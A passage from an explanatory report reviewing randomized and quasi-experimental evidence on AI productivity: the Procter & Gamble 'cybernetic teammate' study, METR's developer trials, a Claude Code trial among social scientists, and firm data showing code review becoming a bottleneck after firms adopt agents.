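A field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble included people working alone, a comparison that Pairit lacked. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 791 of the company's professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. Senior managers would see the best proposals.

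The AI was a chatbot built on GPT-4, so this experiment did not test an agent that edits shared work. Participants given the AI also received an hour of training in using it and a set of recommended prompts, so the results reflect the training as well as the tool.

Experts rated the quality of the proposals without knowing who had written them or under what conditions. The table shows how much quality and change in mood differed, in standard deviations, from those of people who worked alone without AI.

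| | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 154 | 115 | 155 | 126 |
| Quality | 0 | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Average length in words | 381 | 412 | 886 | 925 |
| Change in positive emotions | 0 | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |

AI clearly helped people who worked alone. A gain of 0.37 would move an average proposal past about 64% of those that people wrote alone without AI. The main finding is that one person with AI matched a pair without it. Based on the published figures, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.09 in the pair's favour to 0.35 in the individual's, so one person with AI was at worst slightly behind two people without it.

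The evidence that AI helped pairs is much weaker. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.242). They scored hardly higher than individuals with AI, with no detectable difference in average quality.

Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long as those written without it, which complicates the comparison. Experts may have rewarded the extra detail or recognized a chatbot's style. The mood results have a weakness too, because people had signed up for a programme to learn about generative AI, and some of those who then worked without it may have been disappointed.

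### Proposals that crossed specialisms

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also had the experts rate how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, those from research and development tended to propose technical ideas, while their commercial colleagues tended to propose market-focused ones. With AI, that difference largely disappeared. A proposal's quality did not depend significantly on how technical it was.

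The researchers describe this as AI bridging the gap between departments, but the result comes from people who worked alone, with no exchange between departments. A commercial manager who gets technical suggestions from a chatbot may write a more balanced proposal, but does not find out what the company's engineers have already tried, and the engineers learn nothing from the manager. The experiment did not measure what people learned. It is good evidence that AI can broaden a first draft, which is useful at a company where managers complained that it was hard to get both departments into one meeting.

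AI also helped people who did not regularly work on product development. Those working alone with AI scored 0.32 higher than those working alone without it, while pairs without AI scored only 0.02 higher. The second figure is very uncertain, but the pattern suggests that AI provided some of what an experienced colleague would have.

People without AI did better only at choosing among their ideas. Each individual or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for picking at random. People with AI still ended up with better ideas, because all five were better to begin with. Perhaps pairs who come up with ideas by discussing them know those ideas better than someone who has just read them on a screen. If so, it may help to generate ideas with AI and have two people choose among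 them, which neither experiment tried.

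## Experienced developers working with and without AI

The Procter & Gamble participants worked on real business problems, but only in a one-day workshop. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials on programmers' ordinary work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, but the developers believed that AI had shortened them by 20%. In the second trial, which began in August 2025, AI seemed to save time, but METR does not trust the result because so many developers were by then unwilling to work without AI.

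### A coin flip for each task

The developers in the first trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, splitting large jobs into tasks of up to two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip for each task then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on any changes reviewers asked for.

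Fixing the tasks before randomly assigning them to be done with or without AI made the comparison fairer. If the study had counted lines of code or pull requests, developers with AI might have looked more productive just because they wrote longer code or split one change into three pull requests.

The tasks that drew AI happened to be slightly longer, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the rest. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with the equation

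log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI is allowed, otherwise 0) + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error.

The coefficient b compares tasks that developers expected to be equally long. A value of 0.174 means that AI multiplies the time by e^0.174 = 1.19, an increase of 19%. Without adjusting for expected length, the increase would have been 34%.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI. The table shows how long it would take with AI according to each forecast or estimate.

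| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 (95% interval 102 to 139) |

The developers thought AI had reduced the time they needed by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, the lower bound of the confidence interval, their estimate was off by 22 percentage points.

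The developers' time forecasts correlated reasonably well with how long tasks took, both with AI (0.64) and without it (0.59). They could also tell where AI would be relatively useful. AI did not slow them down on the roughly one-third of tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown grew as the savings they expected fell.

The developers misjudged the overall effect, which is hard for anyone to observe because a developer does each task only once and has no second version to compare it with. Some may also have mistaken easier work for faster work. One said that working with AI felt like less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. But another noticed no difference in effort, so this explanation remains speculative.

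METR (2025) considered presenting the study mainly as a gap between expectation and reality, rather than focusing on whether AI sped people up or slowed them down. The gap is probably the more lasting finding, because better models can turn a slowdown into a speed-up, but they don't show developers how long a task would have taken without AI.

### Five likely causes of the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and judged five likely, ten undecided and six unlikely. They compared subsets of tasks, interviewed the developers and labelled their activity in 128 screen recordings. The evidence for any single cause is suggestive at best, because they randomized only access to AI and, as they warn, the trial was too small to test each explanation properly.

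Excessive optimism about AI is the first likely cause of the slowdown. Developers were free to ignore AI, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down should have stopped using it. Their forecasts and later estimates show that they did not notice. Optimism explains why they kept using the tool, but not what made it unhelpful.

There is better evidence that familiarity with the code may help explain the slowdown. In the second half of the trial, developers rated their experience with each kind of task before learning whether they could use AI. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer who was using an unfamiliar feature of Git, the system that tracks changes to code, estimated that AI had saved three hours, though such estimates proved unreliable. Another said that an agent could not outdo the dedicated maintainer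 of a very specialized part of the code.

The size and age of the projects may also have mattered. Developers complained that AI struggled with large files and made strange changes elsewhere in the code, which they then had to find and remove. But Becker and colleagues studied only well-established projects, with no small, new ones for comparison. They infer the effect partly from earlier trials in which AI helped people write small programs from scratch.

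The evidence is clearest for the fourth cause, unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them read every line that AI wrote, and 56% often had to make major changes to it. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting AI output and 4% waiting for it, or about 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute task, not counting the time they spent writing prompts. They spent less time writing code and looking things up, but this did not make up for the added time.

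The last of the five is unwritten knowledge. A developer who has maintained a project for years may know that an odd-looking line has to stay because older software depends on it. One participant described a case like this and said such context was very hard to give the model. Another said that AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. Unwritten knowledge is a clear case of integration friction, because code can work as intended and still not belong in the project.

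The evidence for this cause comes entirely from what developers said, though a later METR result is consistent with it. According to METR's *Notas de investigación*, a Spanish version of its list of research notes, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. But maintainers can reject a change for many other reasons. Researchers could test the explanation directly by having maintainers write down what they know and giving those notes to the agent on a random half of tasks.

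### Were the developers just new to the tools?

Only seven of the 16 developers had used Cursor before the trial, which is an obvious objection to its results. Becker and colleagues reply that nearly all the developers had used language models, mostly for tens to hundreds of hours, and that METR trained everyone to use Cursor on their own project. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as the rest, and leaving out up to the first eight of each developer's AI tasks made little difference to the result.

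Only two developers in the study had used Cursor for more than 50 hours, too few to settle whether long practice helps. One worked about 25% faster with AI. The other told METR after the paper appeared online that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this second developer down, and including their tasks changes the estimate for highly experienced users from 25% faster to roughly no difference. Becker and colleagues also point out that heavy users might look faster with AI because their skills without it have faded. They therefore list experience among the undecided explanations.

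Several others are in the same position:

- Developers may have used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment. Those who said so slowed down somewhat more than those who used it normally, but the difference was not clear.
- They may have done more work than the task required. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and those who reported expanding their tasks slowed down less than the others.
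- Their first drafts may have been worse. Changes after review took 15 minutes on average with AI and 9 without it, but this could also be due to chance.
- People who rely heavily on AI may have declined to take part.

The researchers found better evidence against some other objections. Developers used AI when they were not supposed to in only 3 of 54 labelled recordings. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with AI, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain the slowdown. The slowdown was also almost the same whether measured from screen recordings (25%) or from the times developers reported for the same tasks (24%).

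The small sample is a more serious weakness. Twelve of the 16 developers appeared to slow down with AI, but 16 volunteers are limited evidence about experienced programmers in general. When Becker and colleagues accounted for random variation in the choice of developers as well as tasks, the confidence interval for the slowdown became somewhat wider. The usual interval starts at 2%, so the wider one might well include zero.

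In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, Goedecke praises the trial for using the best tools of the time, when many studies still relied on GPT-4o or even GPT-3.5. That advantage was short-lived, since most tasks dated from February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus.

### Earlier trials of coding assistants

Before METR's trial, most experiments had found that AI made programmers faster (Becker and colleagues compare several). In a randomized trial at Google in 2024, Paradis and colleagues found that AI cut the time for a programming task by 21%. Cui and colleagues pooled field experiments at three companies and found that developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more pull requests.

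The two figures are closer than they look. If developers work the same hours on pull requests of the same size, completing 26% more of them means spending 21% less time on each (1 divided by 1.26 is 0.79).

Neither result contradicts METR's. Google's engineers did an artificial task that didn't require years of knowledge about one project. The three-company experiments covered real work, but with models weaker than GPT-4, and the number of pull requests can rise simply because people make them smaller. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more finished software, since Chen and Stratton (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that code review becomes a bottleneck after firms adopt agents.

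### The second trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's repeat of the trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. METR again chose at random whether developers could use AI on each task, but paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

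| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | A task of 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 minutes |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | -18% | -38% to +9% | 82 minutes |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | -4% | -15% to +9% | 96 minutes |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither group's result on its own shows that AI saved time. The change since the first trial is somewhat stronger evidence. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, a swing as large as the one from +19% to -18% would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the effect of AI had stayed the same. But the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second covers only the ten who returned, so part of the swing may be due to that difference.

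The new developers' result doesn't quite fit METR's account of the first trial. Many of them worked on smaller and younger projects, where AI should have helped more, yet they appeared to gain less than the returning developers. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why METR distrusts its own figures

By late 2025, many developers did not want to give up AI for half of their work, even when METR paid them to do tasks of their own choosing. Some declined to join the study or dropped out. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

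When developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up, the experiment underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts five of them to 40 minutes and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves 30% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, it saves only 17% of the time on the remaining seven. Random assignment can't correct this, because it balances only the tasks that developers submit. The estimate falls for the same reason when enthusiastic AI users refuse to take part.

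TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found some support for this. AI saved about 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving, so losing tasks of that kind would lower the average. But 12% is still modest. For the true average to be much higher than METR's estimate, the missing tasks would need to benefit far more than even the promising ones that developers submitted. (The developer with the largest apparent gain saved 25%, but the highest of 57 noisy estimates is likely to be too high.)

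Lower pay probably worsened the selection bias. A developer willing to do a tedious job by hand for $150 an hour might refuse to do it for $50. METR believes rising expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long developers spent on a task. In the first trial, a developer using AI was usually working on one task. With an agent, developers often started one task and did something unrelated while they waited. If the agent runs for an hour and needs 15 minutes of attention, recording the full hour makes AI look four times as slow as it was for the developer. Recording only the 15 minutes requires developers to track every switch between tasks. The same problem arose on a small scale with the students who waited for OpenHands.

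Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. This breaks the randomization. If developers tend to abandon the slowest of these tasks, the average time without AI comes out too short, and AI looks less helpful than it is.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saves these developers. The main biases support that conclusion, but other factors could have inflated the estimates. Some developers chose tasks that suited agents, which would make AI look more useful than it is on the work they would otherwise have done. Some also reported that their code quality differed with and without AI. If the code was worse with AI, part of the time saved came from lower standards. If a developer used AI to add tests and documentation, however, the estimates would understate the time saved.

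In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says the new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models, whereas Becker and colleagues, also at METR, call the same data only very weak evidence for how much the speed-up has grown. The more cautious description fits the intervals better. The developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they valued it highly, but the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down.

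### Speed and value in METR's later studies

METR has since tried methods that do not ask anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

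Speed-up and gain in value differ because people take on new tasks when those tasks take less time. Suppose a dashboard takes a developer ten hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, a tenfold speed-up. If the dashboard is worth only two hours of the developer's other work, they would not have built it by hand, so AI has gained them one hour, not nine. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) call tasks like this, where the speed-up is far greater than the gain in value, "Cadillac tasks".

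The survey still measures perceived gains, and METR has reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and keen AI users may have been more likely to do so. METR (2026) was similarly sceptical of a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and considered the survey little evidence about the level of risk.

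Transcripts of people's work avoid some of these problems. In a note for METR (2026), Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and the estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had spent. The person with the largest time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between about 1.1 and 1.5. Deng suggests that trials in which developers do one task at a time may miss gains from running agents in parallel.

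Deng treats the figures as a soft upper limit. They leave out work that people did without an agent, and the model usually estimated longer times than people did in the 34 cases used to check it. In one sample of eight pull requests, people would not have done about 47% of the estimated work without AI.

In a third approach, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, people keep the same split between coding and other work, and their total output grows by

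(growth in coding output)^(share of time spent coding).

Someone who spent a third of their time coding would therefore double their output, since 8^(1/3) = 2, and anyone who coded more than that would gain more. Kwa concludes that AI has plausibly more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic produce. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the assumption that eight times as much code is eight times as much useful work, which METR designed its first trial to avoid.

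METR also examined Anthropic's research from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of what METR saw, because Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Comparing models on one fixed task

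METR currently thinks AI probably helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

METR's newest experiment gives everyone the same task, so participants can't hold back the tasks that AI does best. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a language model's training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

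Counting only active human time also avoids the waiting time that complicated the second trial's measurements. But the pilot covers a single task with an easily measured goal, and the participants had no long history with the code, so it doesn't test the effect of the unwritten knowledge that seemed to matter in 2025. The 1.8 ratio compares two models, so it isn't comparable with the earlier 19%, which compared AI with no AI. A slowdown with Opus 4.6 and a smaller one with Fable 5 could in principle produce the same ratio, though METR's other evidence makes that unlikely. To measure the full effect of AI, METR would need a group of experienced developers willing to do the task without it.

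## Social scientists given a coding agent for two months

METR's trials mostly timed single tasks, but a social science paper also needs a research question, data, an argument, co-authors' comments and a lot of rewriting. In March 2026, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers began a randomized trial, reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), to test whether a coding agent leads to more research. They recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, gave 400 randomly chosen participants two months of Claude Code, and then surveyed this group and a control group over six months.

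The group given access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. It did not submit or post more papers.

Lyttelton and Wilmers opened their trial to researchers, from third-year doctoral students to full professors, who worked with quantitative data and could share an empirical paper or draft from the previous six months. Participants were therefore already producing research. They were probably also more curious about AI than most of their colleagues, since they had volunteered for a study that might give them an AI subscription.

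### What the offer changed

The free accounts changed how people worked, though not dramatically. The table shows the share of each group that used AI for three parts of a quantitative study. (A robustness check repeats an analysis with different reasonable choices to see whether the result holds.)

| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% | 9 points |
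| Analysis | 42% | 35% | 7 points |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% | 11 points |

With 400 people in each group and no missing answers, the margin of error from chance alone would be six or seven points either way for each difference. The difference for robustness checks would then be fairly secure, and the difference for analysis would be borderline. Missing answers would widen the margins.

Missing answers could also bias the comparison, because the two groups had different reasons to reply. Lyttelton and Wilmers offered one group Claude Code and the other extra gift cards with the two follow-up surveys. Someone who tried the agent, found it unhelpful and lost interest had little to gain by answering six months later. If such people dropped out, the remaining answers would make the agent look more useful than it was.

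More robustness checks are welcome if they are good. But analysts in the Greenfields trial usually adopted whichever method their agent favoured, so a check an agent proposes may be less independent than it looks.

After the free months ended, 31% of the participants paid to continue, although they had not been using agents a few months earlier. Paying is a better sign of interest than a questionnaire answer, but it doesn't show that the agent made them more productive. Most of the developers in METR's first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down.

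The study tested Anthropic's own product, and Anthropic's economics team published the results. Lyttelton and Wilmers recruited participants for what they described as an MIT project, with funding from the Gates Foundation and Anthropic. Anthropic also donated the accounts. The company would presumably have preferred to announce more papers, so it counts in the report's favour that the summary says there was no increase. The commercial interest matters more for the 14% figure for new projects, because participants knew whether they had received a free account and may have been generous in deciding what counted as a new project.

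### Being offered an agent and using one

The 14% is the average effect of offering people Claude Code, including those who hardly opened it. Statisticians call this the intention-to-treat effect. Researchers usually report it because they randomized who got the offer, not who used it.

Using the agent can have a much larger effect than being offered it. Suppose that 100 social scientists without a coding agent start 250 projects in six months, and that each person who uses an agent starts one extra project. If 50 of the 100 people offered an agent use it, their group starts 300 projects. If 20 of the 100 people in the control group get an agent on their own, that group starts 270. The offer appears to raise the number of projects by 11%, although using an agent raises the average per user from 2.5 projects to 3.5, an increase of 40%.

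Dividing the effect of the offer by the difference it made to use recovers the effect on users:

effect of use = (3.0 - 2.7) / (0.50 - 0.20) = 1 project per person.

Low take-up in the first group and high use in the control group both narrowed the gap in use between them (0.50 versus 0.20), which reduced the measured effect of the offer. Chen and Stratton note a similar dilution in their data on software firms. They record AI adoption by firm, so their estimates average over employees who use it and those who don't.

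This correction assumes that the offer affected output only by getting people to use the agent. That isn't quite true here, because the accounts were Claude Max subscriptions, which also include Anthropic's ordinary chatbot, and some of the extra projects may have come from that. The corrected figure also applies only to people who used an agent because of the offer, not to those who would have bought one anyway or those who ignored a free one.

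The size of the effect of using a coding agent in this trial depends on how many more people used one because of the offer. That number can't be determined from the table above, because its figures cover AI of any kind. Someone who switched from a chatbot to Claude Code for data cleaning would have answered yes both times.

In the same project's baseline survey, a difference of about a quarter of a project per person amounted to 10%, which implies that people started about 2.5 projects in six months. A 14% rise is then about 0.35 projects each, or 140 among 400 people. If the offer led an extra 30% of people to use an agent, each of them would have had to start about 1.2 more projects to produce that rise, which is a big change but believable for someone who can now try out an idea in an afternoon. If the offer changed the behaviour of only 10%, roughly the size of the gaps in the table,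 each would have had to start 3.5 more, which is hard to believe. So either the offer changed agent use by much more than those gaps suggest, or chance and generous reporting have inflated the 14%.

Averaging over six months also dilutes the effect, because access was free for only two of them and fewer than a third of people paid afterwards. If the offer raised the number of new projects by 42% during the free months and had no effect in the other four, the average increase would be 14%. Some people may also have hurried to start projects while the agent was free and started fewer later, in which case part of the gain would disappear over a full year.

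A university deciding whether to buy subscriptions for its staff needs to know the effect of offering them, since some staff won't use them, while a researcher deciding whether to use an agent needs to know the effect of using one.

### Researchers who had already adopted agents

Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers also followed around 250 people who were already using coding agents when the study began. These voluntary adopters produced more research than non-adopters, and a language-model grader scored their work higher on quality.

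Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports the trial's results alongside a baseline survey of 1,260 people, which covered the previous six months. The survey comparison adjusts for discipline, career stage and the week people responded.

| | Adopters compared with non-adopters | People offered Claude Code compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | About 10% more | 14% more |
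| Working papers posted | About 75% more | No increase |
| Journal submissions | No sign of an increase | No increase |

(A working paper is a draft that researchers put online before a journal has accepted it.)

The two comparisons roughly agree on new projects but disagree completely on working papers. The trial gives no evidence that a department that bought coding agents would post far more papers, though a reader might expect that from the first column alone.

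Researchers who adopted coding agents already differed from those who did not. Of the economists in the survey, 39% used coding agents regularly, compared with 6% of public health researchers. Doctoral students and postdocs were more than twice as likely to use them as tenured professors, and people with typically male names were more than twice as likely as people with typically female names. Researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use them. Adjusting for discipline and career stage accounts for some of these differences, but no survey can fully adjust for ambition. The comparison also did not adjust for university, and researchers at top universities may have research assistants, lighter teaching and better data.

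A modest difference in who adopts agents can produce a 75% gap in output, even if agents have no effect on it. Suppose that prolific researchers average one working paper in six months and everyone else averages 0.25. If 60% of adopters and 20% of non-adopters are prolific, adopters would average 0.7 papers (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25) and non-adopters 0.4 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25), a difference of 75%.

The timing also makes it unlikely that agents caused most of the gap. The survey took place in February and March 2026, about two months after Claude Code became a popular topic in late December. Many adopters had probably used an agent for only part of the six months in question, and most of the papers they posted must have been well under way before they started using one. Having a paper nearly ready may even have led people to adopt an agent, because they had plenty of code to write and a good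 reason to look for help.

Adopters may still have gained from their agents. They may even have gained more than the people in the trial did, because people who expect a tool to suit their work tend to adopt it first, and because adopters had more practice with it by the end of the trial. To measure their gain, researchers would need each person's output from before they adopted, as in a difference-in-differences study. The higher quality scores have the same selection problem, and they come from a language model, which may favour writing that another language model has edited.

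### More projects but no more papers

The simplest explanation for the missing papers is that six months is too short, since a project started in April with a free account would rarely be ready to submit by September. But this explains only the missing papers from new projects. People also had older projects under way, and if the agent sped up the last analyses and checks, they should have submitted some of those sooner.

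The agent may have led people to post more working papers without the trial detecting it. The baseline survey implies that people posted about two-thirds of a working paper each in six months, or 267 among 400 people, and a 14% rise would bring that to about 305. By a rough calculation, a trial with 400 people in each group would detect that rise only about a third of the time. It would detect a 14% rise in new projects about 85% of the time, because people start projects nearly four times as often as they post papers. Output varies more between people than this calculation assumes, so the true chances are lower for both. The absence of extra papers is therefore good evidence against the 75% figure in the adopters' column, but weak evidence against a modest gain.

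Another possibility is that the agent speeds up stages that were never the main delay. In the baseline survey, 97% of agent users had AI write code for them, while only a third of all AI users had ever had it draft prose. If cleaning and analysing data take 30 of the 100 working days behind a paper, and an agent halves them, the paper still takes 85 days. That would eventually allow about 18% more papers, however fast the coding felt. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, a study of scientists who use ChatGPT, make the same general point, that faster work on some tasks may achieve little if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. (Two of its three authors work at OpenAI and the third is a paid contractor there.)

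Agents can also add work at the later stages. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code*, report that agents scored between 77% and 81% on the test their World Bank team uses to hire research assistants. But the code was complex, and the reasons for the agents' analytical choices were unclear. Researchers must work out what those choices were before they can defend them to a journal's referees. Software firms also wrote more code with agents, but had no detectable rise in completed work.

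New projects may also take attention away from old ones. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce at the company. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Social scientists with two months of access were far from that point, but academics have limited time for research, and pursuing a promising new result is more enjoyable than revising an old paper again.

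Or the extra projects may have been weaker, like the dashboard that was worth building only once AI made it quick. If so, more of them will fail. But if the agent helps someone find out quickly that an idea doesn't work, that is still a benefit, and a count of papers misses it.

Limited use of the agent can't explain the pattern by itself. It would shrink the effect on new projects as well as on papers, yet the number of new projects rose. At most, limited use made a small effect on papers even harder to detect.

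The other explanations all predict more new projects and few or no extra papers at six months, so the counts from then can't distinguish between them. They differ in what they predict for later.

| Explanation | What a longer follow-up should find in the group given Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Six months is too short | Papers catch up with the extra projects |
| Later stages are slow | More projects waiting with the analysis done and the paper unwritten |
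| New projects compete for attention | Projects from before March take longer to finish than in the control group |
| The extra ideas were weaker | More abandoned projects, and few extra papers |

The competition for attention may be testable sooner. The baseline survey asked people how they spent their time, and Lyttelton and Wilmers planned follow-ups on similar topics at three and six months. If people given the agent spent less time on writing and revision than the control group did, that would point to competition. If they spent more, the delay would more likely come from checking or writing up the agent's analyses.

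A longer follow-up will also be harder to interpret, because the control group can buy the same tools. Between March and October 2026, regular use of coding agents among the social scientists surveyed rose from 20% to 40%. As control participants start using agents, the difference in use between the groups shrinks, so a lasting benefit could look like one that had faded.

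## Code review after firms adopt coding agents

The evidence on whole firms is quasi-experimental. Lyttelton and Wilmers randomly chose which social scientists got a coding agent, but software firms decide when to buy one. Researchers therefore compare firms, developers or projects that adopted agents at different times. Their outcome measures also vary, and include the code people write, the pull requests colleagues approve and the features that reach customers.

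Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, have the best data on finished work. It comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. The records cover coding activity, calendars, AI tool use, and Jira, a program where teams list their tasks, called issues. A team resolves an issue when its code goes into use, so Chen and Stratton can follow work from the first draft to running software.

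The paper's August 2026 version covered 718 firms, with data up to March. The November 14 version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, with data up to August, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), an engineer's detailed account of the paper. A German podcast episode, *Produktivität mit KI* (Software Architektur im Stream, 2026), gives the same sample.

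### Comparing early and late adopters

Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose firm A adopts agents in March, firm B adopts them in September and firm C never does. From March to August, researchers compare the change at A with the changes at B and C. From September, B counts as an adopter too. Researchers are unlikely to mistake a holiday or an industry-wide hiring freeze for an effect of agents, because firms adopt at different times and such events affect adopters and non-adopters in the same months.

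Chen and Stratton make the usual assumption that the firms would have followed similar paths without coding agents. They defend it by arguing that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and small pilots. If one firm adopts earlier than another because its lawyers work faster, the gap has little to do with how fast either firm is growing. But quick approval may also be a sign of an ambitious firm that is hiring and reorganizing at the same time, which would inflate the estimate.

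Researchers can also get misleading results by comparing new adopters with firms that have already adopted agents. Suppose agents add 10 pull requests a month in a firm's first six months of use and 20 a month in its second six. If firm B adopts agents just as firm A enters its second six months, monthly pull requests rise by 10 at both firms, and comparing B with A suggests that agents had no effect. Newer statistical methods avoid this problem by comparing adopters only with firms that have not yet adopted agents.

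### More code and slower reviews

The table shows the changes after firms adopted agents. The August figures for review time and comments come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which is an AI-written summary, and the November figures come from Woodruff.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
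| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Time to review a pull request | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Resolved issues | No clear change | +14% (borderline) |

Reviewers also asked for changes more often. In the August version, the share of pull requests they sent back rose from 13% to 25%, while the average size of a pull request did not detectably change.

The last row has changed the most. In August, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise in finished work of more than 12%, but in November they estimated a rise of 13.7%. The difference may be because agents improved between March and August 2026 and firms had more time to learn to use them, but the set of firms also changed. Either way, it is no longer safe to say, as Pipeline Mag did in October, that agents leave the amount of finished work unchanged.

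Finished work still grew much less than code did. Pull requests rose 36% and resolved issues rose 14%, so firms needed about 19% more pull requests for each issue they resolved (1.357 divided by 1.137 is 1.19). The issues do not seem to have become bigger jobs, which could have explained the increase. In August, Chen and Stratton used software to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no change in the average. The count of resolved issues may miss some useful work, though, because a programmer who uses an agent to fix a small annoyance in five minutes may never open an issue for it.

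It is also unclear whether firms used the time saved to employ fewer people. The August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but they are much less precise for engineers, whose employment could have fallen by up to 13.8%.

### How volume and quality create a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton explain these results with a model in which AI affects both the number of drafts and their quality, and either effect can overload the reviewers.

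A small example shows how. Suppose a team's reviewers have 125 hours a week, and each round of review takes one hour. Before the team adopts agents, its programmers write 100 drafts a week, and reviewers send back 13% in each round. On average a draft then needs

1 / (1 - 0.13) = 1.15 rounds,

so 100 drafts take 115 hours and the team finishes them all. With agents, the team writes 136 drafts, or reviewers send back 25% in each round, or both. (The percentages echo the paper's, and the rest is invented.)

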